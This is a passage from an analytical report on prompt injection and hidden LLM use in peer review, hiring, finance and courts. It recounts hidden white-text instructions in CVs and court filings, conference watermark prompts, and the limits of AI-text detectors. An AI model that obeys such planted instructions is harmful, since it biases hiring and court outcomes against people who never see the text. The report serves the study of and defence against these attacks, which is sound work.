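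A rater's use of an LLM could also have the same effect as presentation gaming, without a human attacker. If the LLM gives higher ratings to confident wording or long lists, training on those ratings will make the chatbot use both more often. Someone could in principle manipulate the ratings deliberately too, for instance by planting instructions on web pages whose summaries raters have to judge.

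### How many online workers use an LLM

The best-known early estimate of LLM use among crowd workers comes from a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise texts. Using a classifier and the workers' keystrokes, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used an LLM.

In the newest measurement, the rate of AI use depended heavily on which platform the workers came from. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in July and August 2025 to complete surveys about drones and privacy, and looked for signs of AI use such as pasted text. In the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on the research platform Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be chance. All the participants had approval ratings above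 98%, so a good record on Mechanical Turk offers little assurance that a worker isn't using AI.

Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have used an LLM for at least one written answer, even if only to correct the grammar, and could not confirm any individual case. They studied survey answers, and Veselovsky and colleagues studied summaries. Neither group studied ratings of AI output or estimated LLM use among the raters AI companies employ, who may have more training, closer supervision or better pay.

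However, researchers who hire online workers do use them to judge models. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 58 had used them to evaluate models' output and 38 to train models. Forty-four had noticed LLM-written answers, but this counts researchers who noticed at least one case and is weak evidence of how many workers use LLMs. Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

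### What researchers do about it

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed LLM answers, 31 had taken precautions. About two thirds of those 31 had warned workers not to use LLMs, and 61.3% had included attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Fewer had blocked copying and pasting (32.3%) or added puzzles meant to stop automated programs (19.4%).

It isn't clear how well these measures work. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific workers they asked not to use AI, and four of the 50 they didn't ask. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced LLM use but made the answers worse. Some workers who can't paste an LLM's answer may write a careless one of their own. LLMs can also pass ordinary attention checks, so Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding open questions that people and models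 tend to answer differently.

These methods suit written answers better than ratings. A rater who asks an LLM which of two answers is better can click its choice without pasting anything. The website might detect that the rater copied the answers or switched tabs, but not that the rater photographed the screen with a phone.

Detection also achieves little if the researcher keeps the suspected answers. Of the 44, 56.8% removed them, but 13.6% included at least some without any special treatment. An AI company that kept such answers would train its next model partly on the opinions of an existing one.

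### How this differs from peer review

The table compares the four kinds of judge. The last column gives the kind of evidence that planted text can affect their judgments or that someone has tried to use it that way.

| Judge | Who can plant text | Repeated judging | Appeal | Cost of a wrong judgment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewer | Author | Sometimes, after revision | Author can reply | A publication or conference place | Prompts in real papers, experiments |
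| Teacher | Student | Often, all year | Depends on the school | Usually one mark among many | Experiments |
| National examiner | Candidate | Rarely | Formal in Estonia | Access to further education | Experiment |
| Paid rater | Mostly nobody outside the company | Many items in a row | None for a single rating | Small alone, large if repeated | Possible in principle |

Students are marked repeatedly, so they can experiment in a way that most authors can't. A student can hand in one assignment with planted text and one without, then compare the marks. But if a teacher has a 5% chance of noticing the text each time, the chance of noticing it at least once in ten assignments is about 40%. A teacher who knows the student's usual work may also wonder about a sudden improvement.

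Appeals mainly protect students from marks that are too low. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, 69 pupils appealed in 2023 and 96 in 2024, and examiners raised the mark in 51% of the 2023 cases and 60% of the 2024 cases. An appeal might help a pupil whose essay an AI grader misread, but pupils have little reason to appeal against a mark that is too high. Such a mark can harm other candidates, who may miss a university place without knowing why.

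European law treats AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires documentation, risk management and human oversight for them. An exam board cannot meet those requirements if an examiner pastes essays into a private chatbot without telling the board.

A company can give the same item to several paid raters and trust the answer most of them choose. This works when their mistakes are independent, but raters who consult the same LLM tend to make the same mistakes. In written work, 31.8% of the researchers who had noticed LLM use named very similar answers from different workers as a sign of it. When raters only choose between A and B, however, matching answers look like ordinary agreement, which companies usually take as evidence that the ratings are reliable.

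## Are financial analysts, recruiters and judges exposed too?

Companies were writing for software years before ChatGPT existed. Investment funds use software to scan annual reports for bad news, and the companies know it. Job applicants and litigants usually have to guess whether an AI model will read what they send, and some have hidden instructions in their documents in case one does. Corporate reports are therefore a useful test of whether manipulation depends on readers concealing their use of software, or only on their leaving the reading to it.

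### How companies write for software

Public companies in the United States file annual (10-K) and quarterly (10-Q) reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, studied 324,607 of these reports from 2004 onwards to find out whether companies change their wording when they expect software to read it.

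Cao and colleagues measured machine readership with the SEC's server logs, which record the internet address behind each download. They counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. A company whose reports had drawn more machine downloads over the previous four quarters could expect more machine readers for its next report. Half of the ten heaviest downloaders were well-known quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. Machine reading was publicly known, since they cite an SEC estimate that bots made up as much as 85% of document visits.

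The researchers then used a change in how software judged a report's tone. Software had commonly counted negative words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary, but almost three quarters of those words, such as "liability", aren't usually negative in finance. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of negative words for financial text, and it became the leading list for such software. If companies were writing for machines, the companies with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not words in the Harvard dictionary.

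Cao and colleagues found that, after 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads went with a further fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of a report's words on the new list. That is about 5% of the average, or roughly one fewer negative word per 1,000. Use of the Harvard words did not fall, so some writers may have replaced words the software counted with synonyms it didn't. Before 2011, companies with many machine readers and those with few had followed the same trend, which makes it less likely that the change was already under way.

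"Restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged" were among the words that companies in general dropped most. Some of that drop could reflect better times after the financial crisis, but the main result held when the researchers accounted for actual restatements, restructurings and forced CEO departures.

Companies also seem to have weighed the benefits of avoiding the listed words against the risks. Those about to raise money avoided them more, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. Executives adapted their speech too. On calls with investors, those who could expect more machine listeners sounded more positive to voice-analysis software, even after the researchers accounted for how good the company's earnings were. Luke Ellis, the chief executive of the investment company Man Group, was coached to avoid words that algorithms might pick up on.

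It is less clear whether any of this misled investors. The words on the new list predicted share returns less well after 2011, as one would expect if companies had learned to avoid them. But methods of predicting returns often stop working once researchers publish them, because investors start using them.

### How companies write for LLMs

Replacing one word with a synonym is less likely to fool an LLM, which can often recognise bad news in different words. But Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information that executives don't want to highlight. The article doesn't name these companies or estimate how many there are.

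Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try to get a favourable response from an LLM by rearranging a company's 10-K without rewriting its content. Moving a section can help because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. A company that games the presentation of its filing in this way has still disclosed everything the law requires.

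*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) distinguishes an LLM's ability to find information from its use of that information in a judgment. A model can find a footnote in seconds when an analyst asks for it, but may still give it no weight when asked whether to buy the shares. An analyst could easily miss this, because testing the model with factual questions doesn't show whether its recommendation takes the facts into account.

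Companies may also respond by publishing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* finds that after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, voluntary disclosures fell at companies whose information AI processed more heavily. One proposed reason is that AI errors make withholding harder to detect. An investor who gets a confused answer from a chatbot can't tell whether the company withheld something or the chatbot got it wrong.

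Other adaptations are harmless and openly promoted. USTP's *Study*, from an Austrian university and its partners, advises companies how to get ChatGPT to use their annual reports as a source. Reports published as web pages appear in ChatGPT's answers three times as often as PDFs, and the answers are more accurate. According to the study, 47% of private investors use AI tools to interpret financial data or prepare decisions.

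None of this research involves hidden commands. A company would take a considerable risk by planting one, because its filings stay public and anyone can search them, including investors betting against the company.

Analysts can hide their use of chatbots from their own managers, even though funds are well known to use software. In the experiment reported in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025), managers couldn't tell whether analysts had used GPT to prepare a research brief unless the analysts disclosed it. Most managers suspected that analysts had used it, whether or not they had. When analysts truthfully said they hadn't, managers disbelieved them 44% of the time.

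This kind of secrecy makes little difference to the company that wrote the filing. Unlike a conference author, a large company has thousands of readers and can be almost certain that some use an LLM, even if it doesn't know which ones. If a filing misleads those readers' models, rival investors are the most likely to notice, and they can profit from the mistake by reading the filing more carefully.

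### Hidden text in CVs

Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) describes a Reddit post by a job applicant who had searched for months without success. He then hid an instruction in tiny white text in his CV, telling any AI model that read it to recommend hiring him immediately. By his account, he got an interview in less than 24 hours and had two more scheduled that week.

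The blog acknowledges that nobody knows whether the hidden text caused the interviews. If 1,000 applicants try the trick and 3% would have got an interview anyway, 30 will have a success story to post online even if the text does nothing. The other 970 will have little reason to post.

Some job applicants hide prompts for AI models in their CVs. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting these prompts, reports finding "numerous" examples. Almost all were instructions to recommend the candidate or do something similar. One was instead an instruction to write a story about Shrek and Donkey, which is closer to a trap because it wouldn't help the applicant get the job.

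The law firm Alston & Bird writes that applicants "routinely" submit CVs with hidden commands. Neither source gives a rate, so it is unclear how common such CVs are.

There is also little evidence on whether the commands work. A good test would send pairs of similar CVs to real employers, one with hidden text and one without, and compare the number of interviews. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on papers and exams, where the effect of a crude command ranged from nothing to the highest possible mark, depending largely on the model. Much also depends on the employer's software, because a program that only counts keywords can't follow a command, though it might count hidden false qualifications. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, warn that applicants can hide invented skills as well as instructions.

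The use of AI in hiring can be open or hidden. An employer that buys a screening program knows that a machine reads the CVs, even if applicants don't. But when a recruiter pastes CVs into a private chatbot, the employer may not know either. Applicants who hide commands in their CVs evidently expect AI to read them, whether or not the employer knows.

An interviewer may well notice that a candidate lacks the skills listed in the screening results. But the employer never meets the better candidate who missed the interview as a result, so nobody is likely to notice that loss.

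### Hidden instructions in court filings

In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Scott Schlegel, an appeals court judge in Louisiana, asked whether litigants would start hiding instructions for the AI tools that courts use to summarise filings. He called it a thought exercise and hoped he was wrong. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) dates his warning to November 2025.

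Schlegel was concerned about scanned filings as well as white letters. A scanned filing often consists of a picture of each page and a separate layer of text that makes the document searchable. Software reads the text layer, which can differ from the picture the judge sees. Schlegel worried that hidden instructions could bias a summary towards one side, get a defective filing through an automatic check, or move a case to the front of the queue.

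By the following August, courts had punished at least three attempts.

| Place and date | Did the court use AI to review filings? | What exposed the text | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas, Brazil, May 2026 | Yes, Galileu | The AI tool | A fine of 10% of the claim and referral for discipline |
| Bahia, Brazil, July 2026 | Yes, Galileu | The AI tool | Fines and further investigation |
| Connecticut, August 2026 | No | A person who saw odd white space | Loss of electronic filing |

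Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that two lawyers in the Parauapebas case hid white text telling the court's AI to review their petition without challenging it, whatever other instructions it received. One of Brazil's regional labour courts built Galileu, a generative AI tool, according to Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*. Galileu also detected the attempt in Bahia, which is recorded in OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Both attacks therefore targeted a tool that the courts had officially adopted, and neither depended on a judge secretly using a chatbot.

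### The Connecticut case

Matthew Elliott, representing himself, sued New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. A court clerk refused his request for a default, a ruling against the company for failing to respond properly. On 24 July 2026, he filed another motion that contained instructions in white three-point type, telling any AI model to agree with the filing and work towards reversing the clerk's decision.

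The motion had more blank space than Elliott's other filings, which gave the hidden text away. Accounts differ on whether Judge Walter Spader or an employee noticed it first. The court ordered Elliott to explain why it shouldn't penalise him, and he hid more text in his reply. According to the judge's decision, which Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes at length, Elliott submitted two more filings on the morning of the hearing, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden link to a video. These later messages were jokes and contained no instructions for AI.

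Elliott told the judge that he had been auditing the court. Some of its orders consisted only of the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He told 404 Media (*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*) that there were only two possibilities: either the court used no AI and the hidden text would never be discovered, or an AI model would process the text and so confirm that the court used one.

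In fact, a person found it. The instruction was also a poor test, since a ruling in his favour wouldn't have shown whether a model had obeyed him or a judge had agreed with him. Still, Elliott raises a real problem, because a litigant who receives a one-word order can't tell who or what considered the arguments.

Judge Spader worked from a printed copy and denied the motion on its merits. He noted that Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so the attempt could not have worked, but ruled on 6 August that it was still improper. He compared it to having an automated agent secretly contact a juror. In *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions*, Zeller points out that Connecticut's new rule on generative AI didn't cover the case. The rule requires people to verify what their own AI tools produce, and doesn't mention text planted for someone else's tools.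 The judge relied on the older duty to file in good faith.

He let the lawsuit continue but made Elliott submit everything on paper, in person. That should stop white text, which disappears when printed. Elliott told 404 Media that light-grey text could survive on a paper filing that the court later scanned.

404 Media's reporters also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and it ruled against Elliott. When they asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. A law clerk who didn't ask might not have found out about the injection. This was a single test with a weak motion. Techdirt reports that in lawyers' own tests, only some models detected hidden instructions.

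### When courts don't disclose their use of AI

Judge Spader disclosed in his decision that he had used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. He wrote that the reasoning was his own.

Other courts have been less open. In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley published letters from two American federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, who had each withdrawn an error-filled ruling that summer. Neither ruling had mentioned AI. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the ruling from public information in the case's records.

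Nobody has suggested that a litigant manipulated these rulings. But a case's records include the parties' filings, so a clerk who uses a model as Wingate's did could pass it instructions hidden in a filing, without the judge knowing that a model was used.

In both cases, lawyers for the parties pointed out the errors. Courts are more likely than conferences to have their mistakes caught, because the losing side has every reason to read the ruling closely and can often appeal. It can also search the other party's filing for hidden text. But if a manipulated summary leads a judge not to read an argument properly, and the order consists of one word, the losing side has no reasoning to examine.

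Lawyers are exposed too. Bush and Gray report that Judge Spader warned them about material from opponents, such as witness statements and expert reports, that they give to their own AI tools. A law firm that has an LLM summarise thousands of pages from the other side could miss the one document that matters, and the court and the client might not know why.

Patent offices face a similar risk from an AI tool they use openly. American patent examiners have had an AI search tool since 2022, and a competitor can submit documents in someone else's application file. Bush and Gray advise patent lawyers to check the text of such documents before letting an AI tool read them. They also warn applicants against hiding instructions in their own files, because a court that finds deliberate deception can hold the whole patent unenforceable.

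### Manipulation without secrecy

Corporate reports show that people will adapt their writing to software even when its use isn't hidden. The adaptation that Cao and colleagues measured began after the software's word list became public, when companies could avoid the words that counted against them.

In the Connecticut case, by contrast, Elliott didn't know whether the court used AI, but his suspicion was enough to make him try an attack. Uncertainty about whether a court uses AI can therefore encourage attacks. His couldn't succeed, because the court hadn't delegated anything to a model.

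The comparison with finance has limits. The software of 2011 counted words and could not follow instructions, so companies had no reason to hide commands for it. Companies changed only about one word in 1,000, and openness may have little to do with why they changed so little. They can face lawsuits over misleading reports, and those at the greatest risk changed their wording least. An applicant who hides text in a CV risks little more than rejection.

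Secrecy makes more difference to whether anyone looks for manipulation. A fund that knows companies write for its software can test how much a rearranged report changes the result. The Brazilian courts caught both attempts with a tool they had adopted themselves. A judge who doesn't know that a clerk is using a chatbot has no particular reason to check filings for text aimed at one. Even so, the person who found Elliott's text noticed only that a page had too much white space, and wasn't looking for an attack on an AI model.

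## Can institutions detect hidden AI use?

An institution that suspects hidden AI use can plant a trap in the documents it sends out, or run an AI-text detector on the judgments it gets back. ICML 2026 punished reviewers it caught with a trap. The trap was very unlikely to catch anyone by coincidence, but it missed most of the AI use that other methods suggest. Detectors find much more, but they can't reliably tell a review that an AI wrote from one that a person wrote and an AI polished, and many conferences allow polishing.

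### How the ICML watermark worked

ICML's watermark followed a method that Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, had tested on several LLMs. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote that paper and was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the organisers:

1. compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases
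2. drew two phrases at random for each paper
3. hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that told any LLM reading it to include both phrases in the review
4. searched the submitted reviews automatically for the two phrases
5. had a person check every review that contained both.

The last step protected reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it in their review.

A match shows that someone gave the paper to an LLM and that some of the LLM's output ended up in the review, but not how much of the judging the reviewer delegated. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they weren't assessing the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They didn't need to, because the conservative policy banned any use of an LLM.

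### Why a chance match is so unlikely

A simpler method is to search reviews for expressions that LLMs overuse. Rao and colleagues reject this because a reviewer who naturally writes that way would be falsely accused every time. People's writing also changes as they read more AI-generated text, so old reviews are a poor guide to how people write now.

Drawing each paper's phrase at random avoids both problems because the reviewer's style does not influence the draw. If there are W candidate phrases and a human-written review contains m of them, the chance of a false match is m/W.

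A dictionary of 170,000 phrases gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. The chance of a false accusation somewhere in the conference is higher, because a review can contain several dictionary phrases and ICML checked about 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy. The organisers calculated that the chance of even one false match among those reviews was 1 in 10,000.

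A rough example shows how the two figures fit together. Suppose a person wrote every review and each one happened to contain eight phrases from the dictionary. Eight phrases make 28 pairs, so the chance of at least one false match would be at most:

53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false accusation across the whole set. A standard way to limit it, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. Rao and colleagues show that the correction can make a watermark useless. In one of their tests, the hidden text instructed the LLM to begin with an invented citation, drawn from 109,989 possibilities. To keep the overall risk below 5% for 10,022 real reviews from ICLR 2021, each review could carry a risk of only about 1 in 200,000. But a review that contains only one of the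 possible citations carries a risk of 1 in 109,989, which exceeds that limit, so the organisers could never flag anyone.

Rao and colleagues instead add up the risk across all the reviews. The ICLR 2021 reviews contained about 320 of the possible citations, so the chance that any of them matched by accident was at most 320/109,989, or 0.3%. If the total exceeds a set limit, their procedure sets aside the phrases or reviews that contribute most to it, before checking which phrase belonged to which review. With the limit at 0.1%, it set aside 22 of the citations and still found 92 of the 100 AI-written reviews the researchers had mixed in. It wrongly flagged no reviews in this set or among 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024.

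Detection depends heavily on the choice of phrases. When Rao and colleagues used 1,000 rare technical terms instead of citations, nearly every real review contained at least one. Even with the limit at 5%, the procedure had to exclude so much that it found only 4 of the 100 AI-written reviews in the 2021 set.

ICML's figure of 1 in 10,000 covers only coincidences. It excludes, for example, a reviewer who asked a colleague for help and didn't know that the colleague had used an LLM.

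### What ICML found and whom it punished

The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. These were about 1.5% of the reviews under the conservative policy and about 1% of all reviews. Fifty-one of the reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, so the organisers also deleted their other reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

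ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author nominated as a reviewer had broken the ban. These papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers. The other 108 lost only their reviews, because they were not reviewing on behalf of a paper still under consideration. The penalty for the same offence therefore varied widely. It also fell on co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing.

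Papers by other authors were also harmed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that area chairs might have to replace the deleted reviews, and that reviewers whose own paper had just been rejected might stop responding.

Kim and colleagues report that under the permissive policy, the same test matched about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews, or nearly 1,000, but ICML took no action. A match was weaker evidence of a violation here because these reviewers were allowed to upload a paper and have an LLM polish their review. An LLM with the paper in its input might have added the phrases while polishing.

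Both percentages are minimums for LLM use because the test misses anyone whose LLM never received the file or ignored the instruction, and anyone who edited out a phrase.

Assuming about five reviews each, roughly 10,000 reviewers worked under ICML's conservative policy. If 22.5% of those who escaped detection had used an LLM, as in the anonymous survey, a rough estimate is that ICML caught a little under one in five rule-breakers. If the share was closer to Pangram's estimate of almost half, ICML caught about one in ten.

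Those are considerable odds for someone who could lose a paper. The method was public, but many of the 506 presumably hadn't heard of it or didn't think it would affect them.

### The watermark and the attack share a weakness

The watermark is itself a prompt injection. Rao and colleagues describe it as a good use of a known vulnerability and warn that authors could exploit it too, to get better reviews. An LLM that ignores an author's hidden request for praise may also ignore the organisers' hidden instruction to include two phrases.

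Detection could therefore get worse as LLMs get safer. In Rao and colleagues' tests on models from early 2025 or before, 98.6% of reviews included the invented citation when the instruction was hidden in white text. In ICML's own tests about a year later, the success rate was over 80% for most models. The two watermarks were different, so the lower figure may not reflect better resistance. But if reviewers' LLMs had followed ICML's watermark only 3.77% of the time, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol followed planted instructions in OpenAI's tests, ICML would have found about 40 reviews instead of 795.

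The trap may keep working after the attack stops working, because an instruction to include two phrases is harmless and doesn't conflict with the reviewer's request. Some of the prompts that authors hid in real papers probably failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request for weaknesses. But a chatbot that warned its user about any hidden text would defeat both the trap and the attack.

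The shared weakness also makes the watermark more useful against manipulation than its low detection rate suggests. A match means that the hidden text reached the LLM, the LLM followed it, and the reviewer passed on the result. An author's hidden prompt works only if the same three things happen, so the flagged reviews were among those most vulnerable to a crude hidden prompt. By deleting them, ICML removed that risk without having to find out whether any author had tried to manipulate a review.

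The organisers left the matching reviews under the permissive policy in place. They were enforcing a rule about LLM use, which those reviewers may not have broken. But those reviews carried the same risk of manipulation and deserved just as much attention if the aim was to prevent it.

The watermark still misses manipulated reviews that the reviewer has reworded, and those written by an LLM that does not follow hidden instructions but is influenced by presentation gaming.

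### NeurIPS and the dispute over trust

NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the conference bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The hidden instructions called for phrases including "This work addresses the central challenge".

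Some watermark phrases are so ordinary that a person could easily write them. Rao and colleagues tested a watermark with 1,200 ordinary openings, such as "This paper addresses the key problem", and found that about 1.2% of real ICLR reviews began with one of them. When they limited the overall risk of a false accusation to 1%, they detected only 6 of the 100 AI-written reviews in the 2021 set.

NeurIPS may have avoided this problem by requiring several phrases to appear together, and Shah says he shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS organisers. But Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If the phrases were also the same, they weren't drawn at random separately for each paper, so the organisers can't calculate the risk of a false match the way ICML did.

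The organisers told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. They don't appear to have published how many reviewers the prompts caught or what penalties followed.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected on LinkedIn that setting a trap presumes bad faith and damages a relationship that peer review depends on. He thinks conferences should discuss how reviewers can use AI rather than prohibit it. Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and thinks reviewers get too much of the blame for peer review's problems because they are the most visible part of the process.

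A more concrete harm is that reviewers may reject papers by mistake. Auer found hidden text in the first of the eight papers he reviewed, assumed that the authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. He reversed the decision after finding prompts in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them on Reddit. He suspects that other reviewers have rejected papers for the same reason. His mistake was understandable, because authors do hide prompts and a reviewer can't tell from the text who inserted it.

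The NeurIPS organisers say they replied to every reviewer who contacted them about the prompts and told them not to penalise the paper. A reviewer who noticed a prompt and lowered the score without contacting the organisers wouldn't have received that message, and the authors wouldn't have known why their score was low.

Shah, who led ICML's effort, defends hidden prompts as "viable and feasible". He says researchers gave the effort "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who paste in AI-generated reviews without doing any work. He isn't a neutral judge of its reception, but authors who wait months for a decision have good reason to want a person to read their paper.

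The hidden text has no effect until someone gives the paper to an LLM, so it doesn't induce reviewers to break a rule they would otherwise have kept, which is what entrapment usually means. The ICML reviewers had also either asked for the conservative policy or said they would accept it.

The complaint about trust is harder to answer because both sides appeal to trust. Auer is concerned with reviewers' trust in the organisers, while Agarwal and colleagues argue that strong action against violations protects researchers' trust in each other. A conference that plants traps may increase researchers' trust in each other but reduce reviewers' trust in the organisers.

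The harm to innocent authors is easier to prevent. Organisers could tell reviewers at the start that the conference may have inserted any hidden text they find, and ask them to report it without changing the paper's score. This would warn some reviewers who planned to break the rule. But ICML's method was public and still caught hundreds of reviewers, so secrecy may matter less than the NeurIPS organisers think.

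### How accurate are AI-text detectors?

Detectors don't rely on hidden text, so they can also find AI use when the LLM never received the watermarked file. Many open-source detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because LLMs tend to choose predictable words. Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero instead train classifiers on large collections of human-written and AI-written text.

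The most thorough test on peer reviews is by Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, before ChatGPT existed, and had LLMs write, expand or polish reviews of the same papers. This gave them 50,156 reviews of known origin.

The table shows how often three of the five detectors classified a review as AI-generated. For Pangram and GPTZero, it leaves out reviews that they labelled as mixed. The AI-written and polished reviews come from the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied requests.

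| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| LLM also had general advice on reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| LLM expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Person wrote it, LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Person wrote it without an LLM | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

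Fast-DetectGPT was the best of the three open-source detectors, but it missed more than a quarter of the fully AI-written reviews. The two commercial detectors missed very few. Pangram also made no mistakes on the human-written reviews, but this result may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the reviews had been online for years and the company could have used them in training. Saha and colleagues note that Pangram reports an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 for human text.

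### Why polished reviews get flagged

Polishing causes errors because detectors rely on wording, and polishing replaces the reviewer's wording with the LLM's. In one of the reviews that Pangram flagged, the reviewer had called the analysis "quite thorough", and the LLM changed this to "comprehensive" without changing the reviewer's opinion. Saha and colleagues checked the flagged reviews by hand and confirmed that the LLM had not added any technical content.

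An honest reviewer's risk of being falsely flagged depends partly on which LLM they use to polish their review. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B. GPTZero flagged 9.2% of the Qwen-polished reviews. Pangram also classified at least about 1% of human-written reviews as AI-generated after the researchers machine-translated them into another language and back, so people who write in their own language and translate the result are at some risk too.

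Saha and colleagues calculate that even a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations at NeurIPS 2025, which had more than 75,000 reviews. That figure assumes every reviewer wrote their own review and had an LLM polish it, so the real number would be lower.

The proportion of accused reviewers who are innocent depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that, out of 1,000 reviews, reviewers used LLMs to polish 500, which the rules allow, and to write another 200, which is cheating. A detector as accurate as Pangram would flag about 196 of the AI-written reviews and 16 of the polished ones, so about 7% of the accused would be innocent. If LLMs had written only 20 of the reviews, the detector would flag almost all of them and the same 16 polished ones, so more than 40% of the accused would be innocent.

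Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that lets reviewers use AI only for polishing. A complete ban is easier to enforce, because organisers can then also act on reviews that the detector, Pangram, labels as mixed. Pangram labelled none of the human-written reviews as AI-generated or mixed. It gave one of those labels to 92.8% of AI-written reviews even after the researchers ran them through software that disguises AI text. But it classified about three quarters of the polished reviews as human-written, so it would miss most violations that involve only polishing.

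Pangram classified only about half of the ICML reviews under the ban as human-written. One innocent explanation was that reviewers had used ordinary grammar checkers, which the ban allowed. Saha and colleagues tested this by accepting every suggestion that Grammarly, a popular writing tool, made for 100 human-written reviews. Pangram labelled 11 as mixed and none as AI-generated. So even if every ICML reviewer had used such a tool, it would probably explain only about 11 percentage points of the 48% of reviews not classified as human-written. And because Pangram misses so much polishing, the true share of reviews with some LLM use could be above 48%.

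### How much polishing explains

Saha and colleagues also doubt Pangram's claim that AI fully generated 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews. Honest, careful polishing can't explain much of that figure, since Pangram would flag only about 3% of reviews even if every reviewer did it. Mixed authorship is a bigger problem, because when LLMs expanded a human reviewer's main points into full reviews, Pangram classified over 90% of the results as AI-generated.

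The LLM still did much of the work on these reviews. Given the paper and an average of 163 words of notes, it wrote an average of 679 words. The 21% figure therefore probably overstates how many reviewers contributed nothing of their own, but it's a better guide to how many let an LLM write most of the text.

Reviewers who polish a draft carelessly can also delegate part of the review by accident. When they ask an LLM to improve the draft without telling it to preserve the content, it sometimes adds new points, especially if they have also uploaded the paper. In one example, the LLM added a request for more detailed experiments and questioned one of the paper's design choices. Pangram classified around 20% of carelessly polished reviews as AI-generated. A conference may see these as false alarms because the reviewer was trying to follow the rules, but some of the criticism came from the LLM.

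### Can better detectors solve the problem?

A conference has information that a general-purpose detector lacks, most importantly the submitted paper. Saha and colleagues tried three ways of using this information, with little success.

Researchers gave the open-source detectors parts of the paper under review, so that the detectors could measure how predictable the review was given that text. Fast-DetectGPT then found slightly more AI-written reviews, but its error rate on AI-polished reviews doubled to 9.5%. The researchers also had LLMs write 45 reviews of each paper and measured how closely a submitted review resembled them. This method falsely flagged at least 4% of polished reviews and 2% of purely human ones.

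Finally, they trained their own classifier on peer reviews. It outperformed the commercial detectors when it had seen examples from the same LLMs, with an error rate of 1.4% on polished reviews. But when they left Qwen-3-30B out of the training data, it wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews Qwen had polished. Reviewers switch to new LLMs as soon as companies release them, so a conference would have to keep retraining such a classifier and could never be sure it was up to date.

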